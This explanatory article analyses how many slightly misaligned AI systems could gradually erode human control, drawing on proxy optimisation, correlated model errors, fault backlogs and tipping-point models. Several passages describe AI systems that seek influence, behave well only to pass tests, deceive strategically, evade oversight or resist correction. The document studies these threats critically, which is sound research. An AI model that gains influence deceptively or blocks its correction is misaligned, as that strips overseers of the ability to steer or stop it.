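# Gradual loss of control through accumulated misaligned automation and threshold effects

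## What gradual loss of control means

Gradual loss of control is the hypothesis that people could hand tasks and decisions to many artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each slightly misaligned with what people want, and over the years lose the ability to steer or correct them. This could happen without any machine seizing power, and people may never notice the change. Those who take the hypothesis seriously disagree about how the loss would unfold, and sceptics can argue that societies also notice and fix faults.

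### Control

Many writers warn of "loss of control" without defining what people would lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. In their account, being in control means being able to set goals that one has a plausible chance of reaching, and then reach them reliably. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, do not count. For an automated system, control means being able to set its goals, keep it on course towards them, and change or stop it.

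Control requires four things, which an office heating system can illustrate. Someone must be able to choose a temperature and change it as needs change. The system must repeatedly sense the temperature, decide what to do, and act. It must also have enough capacity to handle whatever the weather brings, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called "requisite variety". A boiler that copes in October may fail in a blizzard, and any boiler needs a thermostat that takes readings often enough to keep up with changes in temperature. Finally, if parts of the system pursue goals of their own, those goals must fit the goal of the whole. A failure in any of the four reduces control, even if the other three work.

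The phrase "some control" is right because control exists at several levels, and people can lose it at one while keeping it at another. If a delivery company's driver skids off the road, the company loses control of one truck, but it can send another and still deliver the parcels. If an earthquake stops most of its trucks, it loses control of delivery. Chin and colleagues make the same point with the Titanic, which could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments open to the sea. The iceberg opened five, and the crew lost the ship. The shipping company might still have achieved its higher goal of getting its passengers safely across the Atlantic if there had been enough lifeboats and the crew had filled them in time.

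Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. A driver who steals the cargo controls the truck, while the company does not. But one party can lose control without another gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by fabricated evidence, or journals overwhelmed by fabricated papers, lose some control over their own work, though no AI system has gained it. For this reason, Chin and colleagues hold that AI can already cause people to lose some control while it is still far below superintelligence, the level at which it would greatly outdo humans at almost every mental task.

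Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that outsiders can perturb a political system or a public debate but never command it. If they are right, humanity has no control over its civilisation to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that people have real but imperfect control if they can watch how a system behaves and shape its conditions so that it tends towards what they want. The reply is good, but it relies on a weaker definition of control. Gradual loss would then start from the limited and uneven control that people now have over markets and ministries.

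### Misalignment

Misalignment is a difference between what an automated system does or pursues and what the people it serves want. Suppose an insurer automates its claims desk and scores the new system on how many cases it closes each week. Closing a case usually means settling it fairly, but refusing a claim also closes the case, often sooner than paying it would. A system tuned to the score will therefore drift towards refusing the claimants who are least likely to appeal, without any malfunction or intent to harm. Misaligned automation means tasks and decisions that people have handed to systems like this one, even where the misalignment is slight.

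This fault existed before AI. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver whose bonus depends on scanning each parcel at the right address. The driver scans the parcels there but then keeps them. They compare this with Wells Fargo, where a target for extra accounts per customer gave bank staff a reason to open fake ones. A goal can also suit its purpose at first but stop doing so as circumstances change and nobody revises it.

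The word "slight" can mislead here, as a little mathematics shows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of the ways AI might lead to permanent catastrophe, compares the score a system maximises with the value people really place on the result. Write $S(\pi)$ for the score of a way of working $\pi$, and $H(\pi)$ for its real value. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every way of working open to the system, then the real value of the one with the best score is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available. This is because the score can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high for the chosen option and at most $\varepsilon$ too low for the best one.

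So a small misalignment does small damage if it is small everywhere, but the insurer cannot know whether it is. The insurer tested the score against the methods of human adjusters, who used to assess claims, and found little misalignment there. A system that searches for high scores will try methods no adjuster ever used, and some of the highest scores may come from methods for which the misalignment is large.

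Misalignment is different from loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but people can also control a misaligned one if their safeguards are good enough. The insurer loses control only when it can no longer audit the refusals, rewrite the score or switch the system off.

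### From use to permanent loss

Discussions of AI tend to conflate four conditions that the insurer could pass through one at a time. While its adjusters still handle cases by hand, the insurer is using automation. Once it has let them go, it depends on automation. It can still switch the system off, but doing so would create a backlog that nobody could clear. It has lost influence when its instructions stop changing what happens. Managers might order more generous settlements, read reports showing that settlements are generous, and never find out that the system settling the claims also produces the reports and is tuned to the same kind of score for both. The loss is permanent if the insurer also has no realistic way to reverse it, with no staff to rehire, no rival supplier, and no regulator able to force a change.

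Sienicki and Sienicki apply this last test to humanity as a whole. People would be permanently disempowered if they had lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and had no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence, temporary delegation and temporary interruptions of control do not meet the test. People must be unable to reverse the arrangement in practice, so the insurer's right to cancel at a month's notice is not enough to preserve control if no one else can do the work.

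The test is strict and hard to apply because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of permanent loss therefore needs to explain why every route to recovery would stay closed. They define $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, between 0 and 1, as how much effective influence people have at time $t$, and $Q_{\text{agency}}$ as the probability that people keep or regain that influence once a hazardous process is under way. The probability of permanent loss is then $1 - Q_{\text{agency}}$. Nobody has calibrated either quantity, but the distinction is useful because one can be high while the other is low. A society in the middle of a crisis may have little influence but be very likely to regain it, while a comfortable society that is dismantling its alternatives may have plenty of influence but be unlikely to keep or regain it.

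In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people could not undo this, because they would have no other way to get the work done and because the system they had built could stop them. These obstacles are separate. The first could arise even with software that never resists correction, and Sienicki and Sienicki list ordinary remedies for it: independent fallback systems, people who keep their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over. The second requires a stronger assumption, that the systems would act against attempts to correct them.

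### Gradual loss and sudden takeover

People usually picture AI catastrophe as a sudden event in which a single powerful system surprises its makers and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two fast routes to such an outcome. Someone might release a capable AI agent without safeguards, or a developer might turn AI research over to AI. For the second route, the paper imagines 10,000 copies of a system that works at a hundred times human pace, and estimates that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year.

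Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower route, which they call erosion of control. In their account, firms that decline to rely on AI fall behind firms that do. Operations run by AI then move at a pace that only more AI can match, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching the AI off eventually becomes about as disruptive as shutting down the power grid. Each step is a "small, apparently sensible" decision that saves time or money. The account of the incentive is persuasive, but the forecast depends on cautious firms losing out to competitors at every stage, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how strong that pressure is.

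How quickly people lose control is a separate question from whether AI systems resist oversight. The International AI Safety Report, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Gradual loss is often passive, but influence could also pass slowly to systems that evade correction. A slow build-up could also end abruptly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) briefly summarises Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point.

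Active loss of control has some empirical support, but the case for passive loss of control still rests mostly on argument. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that might let an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. No study showed convincingly that its results would carry over to real deployment, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review lags behind current technology. It did not cover passive routes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as more likely than instantaneous emergence, but this rating is a forecast.

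### Christiano's two-part account

Much of that argument goes back to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano set out to replace the picture of a sudden takeover with one that seemed more realistic. Christiano says the separate concerns are not new, but the post joined them into one story with two parts.

The opening part of Christiano's account is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign can test a hundred messages and keep whichever persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find out in the same way whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search vast numbers of strategies for whatever scores best. It therefore becomes easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase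 wealth on paper than real control over resources. At first, people notice when a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what they want) goes wrong, and they improve it. As the economy grows more complex, improving proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, aimed at its own measurable target. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of optimised systems works against large attempts at reform. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and thought there might never be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong, and that many would be getting richer in the meantime.

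The other part of *What failure looks like* describes patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as organisms and companies focused on growth do. Training tries out enormous numbers of policies, or rules for choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence would also perform well, because a system has to perform well to be trusted with more. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for worry is that many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while only a narrow range matches what the designers intended. But training changes policies in small steps, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to improve performance.

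Once established, these patterns would be hard to remove, because any test for good behaviour also rewards the appearance of it. They would stay useful and inconspicuous until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. In the "going out with a bang" scenario, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could then set off a cascade of failures, leaving people unable to get rid of the systems that had gained influence. Christiano also allowed for a quiet version, in which military leaders one day give an order and nothing happens.

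The two parts need different evidence. Measurable proxies cause harm without any hidden aim in the software, and the Wells Fargo accounts are already a small-scale example of the mechanism among people. The influence-seeking part requires AI systems that behave well in order to gain influence, so the findings on strategic deception are the most relevant evidence, despite their weaknesses. One early commenter on the post thought AI could go wrong in too many separate ways for a single story to cover most of the danger, and feared that a vivid story would draw attention away from the others. Another complained that the gentle tone was misleading, because systems that ended up running the armies could take everything by force. Christiano conceded in the post that very fast progress would make events more like a sudden loss of control.

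### Reinforcing and corrective feedback

Both parts of the story depend on feedback, in which the result of a change acts back on its cause. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more of the same change. If someone puts a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a faint sound from the speaker, the amplifier makes it louder, and the speaker plays it back into the microphone. Within a second or two, the sound becomes a howl. In corrective feedback, a change provokes a response that reduces it. When a room cools, for example, a thermostat switches on the heating and the room warms again.

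The insurer has both kinds of loop. Quick refusals save money, and the savings pay for automating another department, leaving fewer people who could recognise a wrongful refusal. Meanwhile, claimants complain, a newspaper takes up their case, a regulator intervenes, and the insurer rewrites the score. Which loop dominates depends on their strength and speed. Reinforcing loops can level off, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and responses can damp a disturbance before it spreads. Corrections can also make a problem worse, just as braking hard in a skid can send a car into a full spin.

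In these terms, Christiano forecasts that correction will work for a while and then fall behind. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described institutions that drift away from people once the institutions no longer need them. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they made it a research priority to find any threshold at which this happens. Whether correction keeps up depends heavily on who or what does it. If AI systems become too fast and complex for people to check, other AI systems will have to check them, and the checkers' training will also have rewarded whatever scored well.

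## How small misalignments add up or cancel out

The errors in ten thousand slightly wrong decisions can almost cancel out, or they can all go in the same direction and add up to a large one. The total also depends on whether people correct errors faster than new ones appear.

### Independent errors and shared bias

Suppose the insurer's system settles 10,000 claims, and each payment misses the fair amount by about £100, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't help predict the next, they largely cancel. The average payment is typically off by £100 divided by the square root of the number of claims, or £100/100 = £1, so the insurer's total bill is off by about £10,000.

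Now suppose the system also underpays every claim by £5. No claimant would notice this among random errors of £100, but the underpayments do not cancel out, because they are all in the same direction. Claimants lose £50,000 in total, five times the typical total from the random errors, even though each random error is twenty times as large. The gap widens with more claims, because the total underpayment grows in proportion to the number of claims, while the typical total random error grows only with the square root of that number.

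An auditor who checks 100 claims will find an average error that varies by about £10 through chance alone, which is enough to hide a £5 bias. Reducing the chance variation to £2.50 takes 1,600 claims. Even then, the auditor must know what a fair payment would have been. If a biased AI model supplies that figure, checking more claims won't correct the error it introduces. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that judge other models' work, where testing more tasks reduces random variation but not the judge's bias.

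Independent errors cancel only in pooled quantities. An overpayment to one claimant offsets an underpayment to another in the insurer's budget, but it does not help the person underpaid. If the errors follow a bell curve, and overpayments and underpayments both count as harm, the 10,000 payments are wrong by about £800,000 in total. That harm has no common direction, so it does not by itself pull the insurer away from fair settlement.

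Most real errors are neither fully independent nor identical. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $n$ errors is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right].$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, leaving only the second. With a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error in the insurer's average payment is about £10 instead of £1, and averaging over 10,000 decisions reduces the error no more than averaging over 99 independent ones.

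Some evidence suggests that AI errors are often random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave several 2025 models the same tasks at least 30 times each and split the error into bias, which persists across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Averaging repeated answers from one model reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias.

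These results count against the idea that capable systems drift steadily towards a wrong goal. But the tasks had clear right answers, so we can't learn much from them about systems whose designers chose the wrong target, as the insurer did. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from badly specified objectives would dominate as models improve. They also point out that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and an agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average over 30 attempts.

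### Different models, same mistakes

Using several different models makes errors more independent, but less so than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

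One obvious explanation is that some questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts $k$ judges whose errors have average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

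$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Across three datasets, Kohli estimates that the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes and human annotators to 4.0 to 5.8, so people also share mistakes, but fewer.

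Adding more models barely changes this. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models still supplied only about two effective votes on the same kind of task. In small panels, however, replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones made the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

Average correlation can also understate how often models all fail together. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed together on 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the rate their pairwise correlations predict. That figure rests on just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports shared errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies'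 models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. However, the human figures come from different questions, and some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event surprises everyone.

For oversight, what matters is how often a checker accepts the same false claim as the system it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this rate as

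$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If those shares are 10% and 5%, independent models both accept 0.5% of false claims, while models whose errors overlap as much as possible both accept 5%. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, so half of what the better model misses gets past the other as well. In tests on 15 models, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but left the rate of shared mistakes almost unchanged. A more accurate checker may therefore be worth more than a more exotic one.

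Shared judgements can also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates, so not all of the gap is due to error, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

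All of this evidence concerns mistakes, and systems that make the same mistakes about grammar or algebra do not necessarily share a tendency to depart from what people want. Misalignment can add up across an economy only if the errors also favour similar outcomes. Similar training data and commercial targets make that plausible, but these studies do not test it. Biases can also oppose each other, as when an insurer's system underpays and a claimant's system exaggerates the damage.

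### Faults as a backlog

Bias makes errors add up only for as long as people leave it uncorrected. One can picture uncorrected faults as water in a bath, with new faults flowing in and repairs draining it. Suppose 200 new faults appear each year and people repair 40% of the faults that were open at the start of the year. If $S_t$ is the number open in year $t$, then

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + 200 - 0.4S_t.$$

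The backlog settles at 200/0.4 = 500, where repairs equal new faults. Starting from zero, it rises to 200, 320 and 392 in the first three years, closing 40% of the remaining gap to 500 each year. If the inflow doubles, the backlog settles at 1,000. Even a large rise in faults produces a limited backlog because of the assumption that repairs increase whenever the backlog does.

That assumption fails once the repairers are fully occupied. Suppose they can fix at most 200 faults a year and reach that limit when 500 are open. If the number of new faults then rises from 200 to 220 a year, the backlog grows by 20 every year without limit. Cutting new faults back to 200 a year stops the growth but does not remove the extra faults.

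Correlated errors can have the same effect even without a cap on repairs. Suppose 200 new faults still appear each year, but 20 of them are of a kind that no checker detects. The detectable backlog settles at 450, while the hidden one grows by 20 a year.

| Open faults, starting from 500 | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 new a year, 40% repaired | 500 | 500 | 500 |
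| 220 new a year, 40% repaired | 546 | 550 | 550 |
| 220 new a year, at most 200 repaired | 600 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 200 new a year, 20 of them undetectable, 40% of the rest repaired | 554 | 650 | 950 |

In both cases where the backlog grows without limit, it grows at a constant rate. It would grow faster if open faults caused new ones, a possibility that matters most for AI systems that build their successors.

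Software security is an example of strained repair. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that since April 2026 businesses and public bodies have been unable to patch flaws as quickly as AI finds them. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI makes reports easy to generate, but people need hours or days to assess each one. He adds that confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), maintainers of the Linux operating system can barely keep up.

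These figures count flaws found, not flaws created, so they do not show that software is getting worse. A longer queue of known flaws may mean fewer unknown ones. There is also some evidence that new flaws are increasing. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to growing "security debt", the security work that developers have put off. The cap on repairs can also be raised. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws, as Hendrix and Faler note, though a run of outages in November suggested that rushed patches were breaking things.

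### Optimising an incomplete goal

Random faults need a common cause to push in the same direction, and optimisation can supply one. Economists have long known that a contract cannot cover everything the parties care about. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued that designers of AI objectives face the same problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised the idea in a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

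In their model, people value $L$ features of the world, and more of each is better. Limited resources force trade-offs between them. People give a robot a proxy that mentions only $J$ of the features, where $J$ is less than $L$, and never revise it. The robot then raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

According to the theorem, if the robot's work settles down, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, and get a better score, so its work has not yet settled.

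Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total value of 16, and no score can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four scores equal 5. The system then continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

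Here the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A further theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. This is consistent with the earlier result that a misalignment of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere causes a loss of at most $2\varepsilon$, because omitting a feature that can fall a long way creates a large misalignment in some states, even if the misalignment looks small at the start.

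The model's most questionable assumption is that cutting an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy. In practice, readers may abandon a dull or hostile website, which reduces its revenue. Where omitted goods support measured ones in this way, optimisation protects the omitted goods up to a point. But including the real goal in the proxy is not enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy attaches a large reward to the real goal and a small one to an intermediate step. The system earns more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step, so it never pursues the goal.

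The assumption that the proxy never changes fails when people can intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people observe the results at regular intervals and then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the content example, people would stop the system when all four scores reached 5, because favouring revenue and engagement would bring no further benefit. More generally, if the proxy always consists of the features that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, each short step improves the outcome.

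This guarantee has conditions. The robot must not waste resources, since a robot that destroyed a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue could do net harm before anyone reacted. It must not change the world too much between updates or obstruct them, and people must notice what they left out. Christiano's forecast that proxies will become too hard to improve implies that some of these conditions will eventually fail.

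Designers could instead stop the robot from affecting anything the proxy omits, but that is difficult without a full list of what it omits. They could also limit the robot's capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and a moderately capable system can be useful. The main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which makes human wishes look much harder to describe than they are. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but leaves open when continually updating the goal would be enough to avert catastrophe.

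Small misalignments accumulate only if correction cannot keep up with them and they either keep pushing in one direction or cause harm that nothing offsets. A shared bias alone is not enough. For example, if an insurer underpays every claim by £5 and an auditor catches the error after 1,600 claims, claimants have lost £8,000, which the insurer can pay back.

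## What a threshold is and how to recognise one

Removing the cause of a change does not always reverse it. Several accounts of gradual loss of control hold that society could cross a threshold beyond which ordinary repair stops working. The word "threshold" covers at least five different things, and only some of them make a loss hard to reverse.

### Five meanings of "threshold"

Some thresholds are lines that analysts draw. A regulator might say that an insurer has lost control of its claims once people review fewer than 10% of refusals, even though nothing special happens at 10%. Environmental policy uses similar lines, such as "safe operating spaces", which limit how much pressure people should put on nature. *Empirical Pressure-Response Relations Can Benefit Assessment of Safe Operating Spaces* (Lade and colleagues, 2021) explains that these limits mark what people find acceptable, and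 that nature need not behave differently beyond them.

Crossing a capacity limit changes how a system behaves, but the change need not be permanent. For example, a backlog of faults grows while faults arrive faster than the maximum repair rate, and shrinks again if arrivals drop below that rate.

Harder cases are easier to see in an equation. Let $x$ be how much control a society has, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose that it changes at the rate

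$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(x-a).$$

This model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real society. One can read $x$ as a society's capacity to correct its automated systems and $a$ as the pressure that erodes control, such as competition to automate. Control grows when capacity exceeds pressure and shrinks when capacity is below it. The factors $x$ and $1-x$ keep control between 0 and 1.

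Suppose $a = 0.3$ and time is measured in years. A society at 0.35 gains control at about 0.011 a year and eventually recovers fully, while a society at 0.25 loses control at about 0.009 a year and declines to zero. A basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to the same stable state, and 0.3 is the boundary between two such basins. Both societies change so slowly at first that an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

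A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the resting states. In the equation, one occurs when $a$ reaches 1. A society at full control recovers from small shocks while $a$ is below 1, but once $a$ is above 1, the slightest loss of control starts a decline to zero. Another bifurcation occurs at $a = 0$, below which any society with even a little control recovers completely. The boundary between recovery and decline exists only while $a$ is between 0 and 1. Because the factor $(x-a)$ builds this boundary into the equation, the equation can show how a threshold would work, but not that any society has one.

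A point of no return is the last moment when the available remedies still work. It depends on the remedies as well as the system, and it can come long after the system has crossed a boundary.

### Shocks, speed and hysteresis

Suppose pressure $a$ rises slowly from 0.3 to 0.7 in a society with full control. Control stays at 1, but the shock needed to tip the society into decline shrinks from 0.7 to 0.3. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) uses "resilience" to mean the size of a basin of attraction, and warns that an ecosystem can lose resilience while looking almost the same.

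This matters because shocks are partly random. Suppose there is one shock a year with an average size of 0.1, and large shocks are exponentially rarer than small ones. Ignoring damage left over from earlier years, a shock bigger than 0.7 would come about once in 1,100 years, and one bigger than 0.3 about once in 20. Smaller shocks can also add up. If two shocks of 0.2 arrive close together, control falls to 0.6, which is safe when $a = 0.3$ but not when $a = 0.7$. The society also recovers more slowly at the higher pressure, which might serve as a warning sign but also makes it more likely that the next shock will arrive before control has recovered.

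The speed of change can matter too. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish tipping caused by a bifurcation, by random noise, and by conditions that change faster than the system can follow. In *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019) studied a model of plants and the animals that eat them. The animals thrive if plant growth speeds up slowly, but die out if it speeds up quickly because the plants outgrow them, as when plants grow too tall for rabbits to graze. The animals could have survived at the final rate of plant growth if it had arrived more slowly.

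The illustrative equation shows a simpler version of this race. Suppose a society is recovering from a shock and its control has reached 0.5, with $a = 0.3$. If $a$ jumps to 0.7 immediately, control declines to zero. If the jump comes three years later, control has already passed 0.7 and the recovery continues. So how fast a society automates could decide the outcome, even if the eventual amount of automation is the same.

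Hysteresis means that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change. Suppose $a$ rises above 1 and control collapses almost to zero. Reducing $a$ to 0.3, where it began, does not restore control, because a society with so little control is now in the basin of the collapsed state. Control starts to grow again only when $a$ falls below 0, which would mean replacing the pressure with something that rebuilds control.

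Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Phosphorus pollution destroyed much of the lake's underwater vegetation in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The plants came back in the 1990s, but only after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared. Plants keep the water clear, and clear water lets plants grow, so the lake tends to stay either clear with plants or murky without them.

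### Points of no return

Suppose a society has full control but faces pressure of 0.7, and a shock cuts its control to 0.65. Control is now below the boundary and will decline to zero without help. People can still prevent this if they reduce the pressure before control falls below the boundary for the lower pressure. The table shows the results of acting at different times.

| Years after the shock | Control | Pressure cut to 0.3 | Pressure cut only to 0.5 |
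|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | recovers | recovers |
| 4 | 0.57 | recovers | recovers |
| 6 | 0.49 | recovers | declines |
| 8 | 0.36 | recovers | declines |
| 9 | 0.27 | declines | declines |
| 12 | 0.07 | declines | declines |

People have about 8.7 years if they can cut the pressure to 0.3, but about 5.8 years if they can cut it only to 0.5. In the second case, the point of no return arrives while the society still has half its control. A weaker remedy makes the point of no return come earlier, but an observer would see no difference before then.

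There can still be time to act after conditions pass a bifurcation. Ritchie and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, found that a system can escape collapse if conditions pass the bifurcation by a small enough amount and return soon enough. The largest safe overshoot falls with the square of the time spent beyond the bifurcation, so an overshoot that lasts twice as long must be about a quarter as large. This rule holds for slow changes near the bifurcation. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016) similarly finds that there is more time to rescue a system when conditions change more slowly.

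But quick reversals are not always safe. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek found cases in their plant and animal model where reversing the trend caused the collapse it might have been meant to prevent. A hospital could suffer a similar collapse if it switched off its scheduling software overnight, before anyone had relearned how to draw up a rota.

### Disempowerment spirals

The equation assumes that a society with less control is worse at regaining it. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* gives a reason this might be true. It defines a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. For example, organised criminals who take over a city intimidate witnesses and bribe the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and minor infections can then become fatal.

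The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts: reasoning (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it), and, for groups, coordination. An insurer that has laid off its adjusters and relies on its claims system's own reports could lose both reasoning and implementation. Coordination can also fail, because each insurer may refuse to pay for human reviewers unless its competitors do, even if all of them would be safer with reviewers.

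*Disempowerment spirals* argues that the point of no return usually comes well before the victim is ruined. A company may have lost too many key employees to rebuild a healthy culture while its sales still look good. One spiral can have several such points. In a pandemic, people might first lose the chance to contain the disease, then suffer permanent economic damage, and later lose key institutions. The essay therefore recommends spending more effort on noticing and containing problems early, and less on imagining how they would end.

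This is a plausible explanation of why people might fail to stop a problem even after it became severe. But in most of the examples, the response failed. Most infections provoke an immune response that defeats them, and HIV is unusual because it attacks the immune system itself. A threat may also strengthen the response, as when governments tightened airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The essay acknowledges that it lacks a "tight argument" that most existential risks would take the form of a spiral.

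A spiral also need not produce a threshold. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) point out in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* that reinforcing feedback creates two stable states only if it is strong enough. In a murky lake, extra murkiness must at some point generate more murkiness faster than the water clears. Weaker feedback makes the lake respond more steeply to pollution, but the lake recovers when the pollution stops. Showing that automation could trap a society would therefore require measuring the strength of the loop between lost skill and further automation, as well as showing that the loop exists.

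### The dispute among ecologists

Ecologists have looked for thresholds for decades and disagree about how common they are. In 2001, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues reviewed evidence from lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans, and judged the case for alternative stable states to be strong in several important ecosystems. One of their examples is the Sahara, which had extensive vegetation and lakes until about 5,000 years ago. Gradual changes in the Earth's orbit altered the amount of summer sunlight, and the region abruptly turned to desert. Models suggest that the plants had been promoting the rainfall that kept them alive.

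Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that financial markets and the climate, like ecosystems, can have tipping points. This made thresholds seem like a general feature of complex systems. However, examples of striking collapses can't show how often ecosystems collapse rather than decline gradually.

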